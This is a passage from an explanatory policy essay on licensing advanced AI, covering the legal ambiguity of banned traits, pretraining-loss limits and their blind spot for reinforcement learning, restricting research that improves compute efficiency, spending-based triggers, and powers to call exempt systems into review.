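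Read literally, the list could ban much existing AI, because almost any chatbot can deceive a person if a user asks it to bluff in a card game. Officials would presumably require serious deception or substantial help, and would then have to decide what counts as either. The list's legal effect is also uncertain. Roll Call describes the characteristics as banned, while Stan reports that the bill's summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. If self-modification is only a warning sign, the department would have to decide how to respond to it.

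OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training, so a lower loss means a better model. A company could not get round a loss limit by using a more efficient algorithm, because the improvement would show up in the loss.

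Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for success. A developer could stop at the permitted loss and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at AI research. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for the numbers to be comparable. Somebody would still have to judge whether monitoring had improved enough to allow the next step, and licensing bodies already find that kind of judgement difficult.

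### Slowing the research that ages the threshold

To keep its thresholds useful, MIRI's treaty would restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training. If the restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 10^26 FLOP today after about 17.5 years instead of 4.2. Scher and colleagues describe a steady loss of control without such restrictions. The size of chip cluster that inspectors have to find would shrink by two-thirds every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

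They think officials could enforce the restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The whitelist of training methods would help too, because a new method in an approved run would be evidence of forbidden work.

This remedy does the most to slow ageing, but officials would struggle to tell which narrow research will also advance general AI, as the transformer showed. A method for training chest-scan models with half the data may work as well for language models. If officials refused every method that might advance general AI, they would stop much useful work on narrow AI.

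### Bringing an exempt system into review

Lawmakers could also require a licence once a developer's spending passes a threshold. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggests using annual spending on AI research or computing. A company could not avoid this trigger by splitting a run or distilling a model, because the law would cover all its AI work. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* would first apply audits to the ten to twelve developers that spend roughly $10 billion a year or more. It acknowledges that abilities spread to other firms through distillation, later training and published models, sometimes too fast for a spending threshold to catch. It therefore proposes further triggers, such as a mid-sized developer demonstrating an advanced ability. Somebody would have to decide when a developer had done that.

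A call-in power lets officials handle such cases individually by ordering the developer of an exempt system to apply for a licence, much as the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. If incident reports showed that a small distilled agent had begun to improve AI algorithms, officials could call it in without lowering the threshold for every other small model.

The power to call systems in needs the same safeguards as an exemption that can lapse, such as incident reports and evidence of a named ability. The law could also let officials move a system into a stricter tier immediately for a few weeks, but require a legislative vote to move a whole class of systems into a looser one. This would make it much harder to weaken the rules unnoticed. Officials who fear blame would still have a reason to keep calling systems in, so developers would need a quick appeal. The judges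 hearing it would have to decide how dangerous a small model can be.
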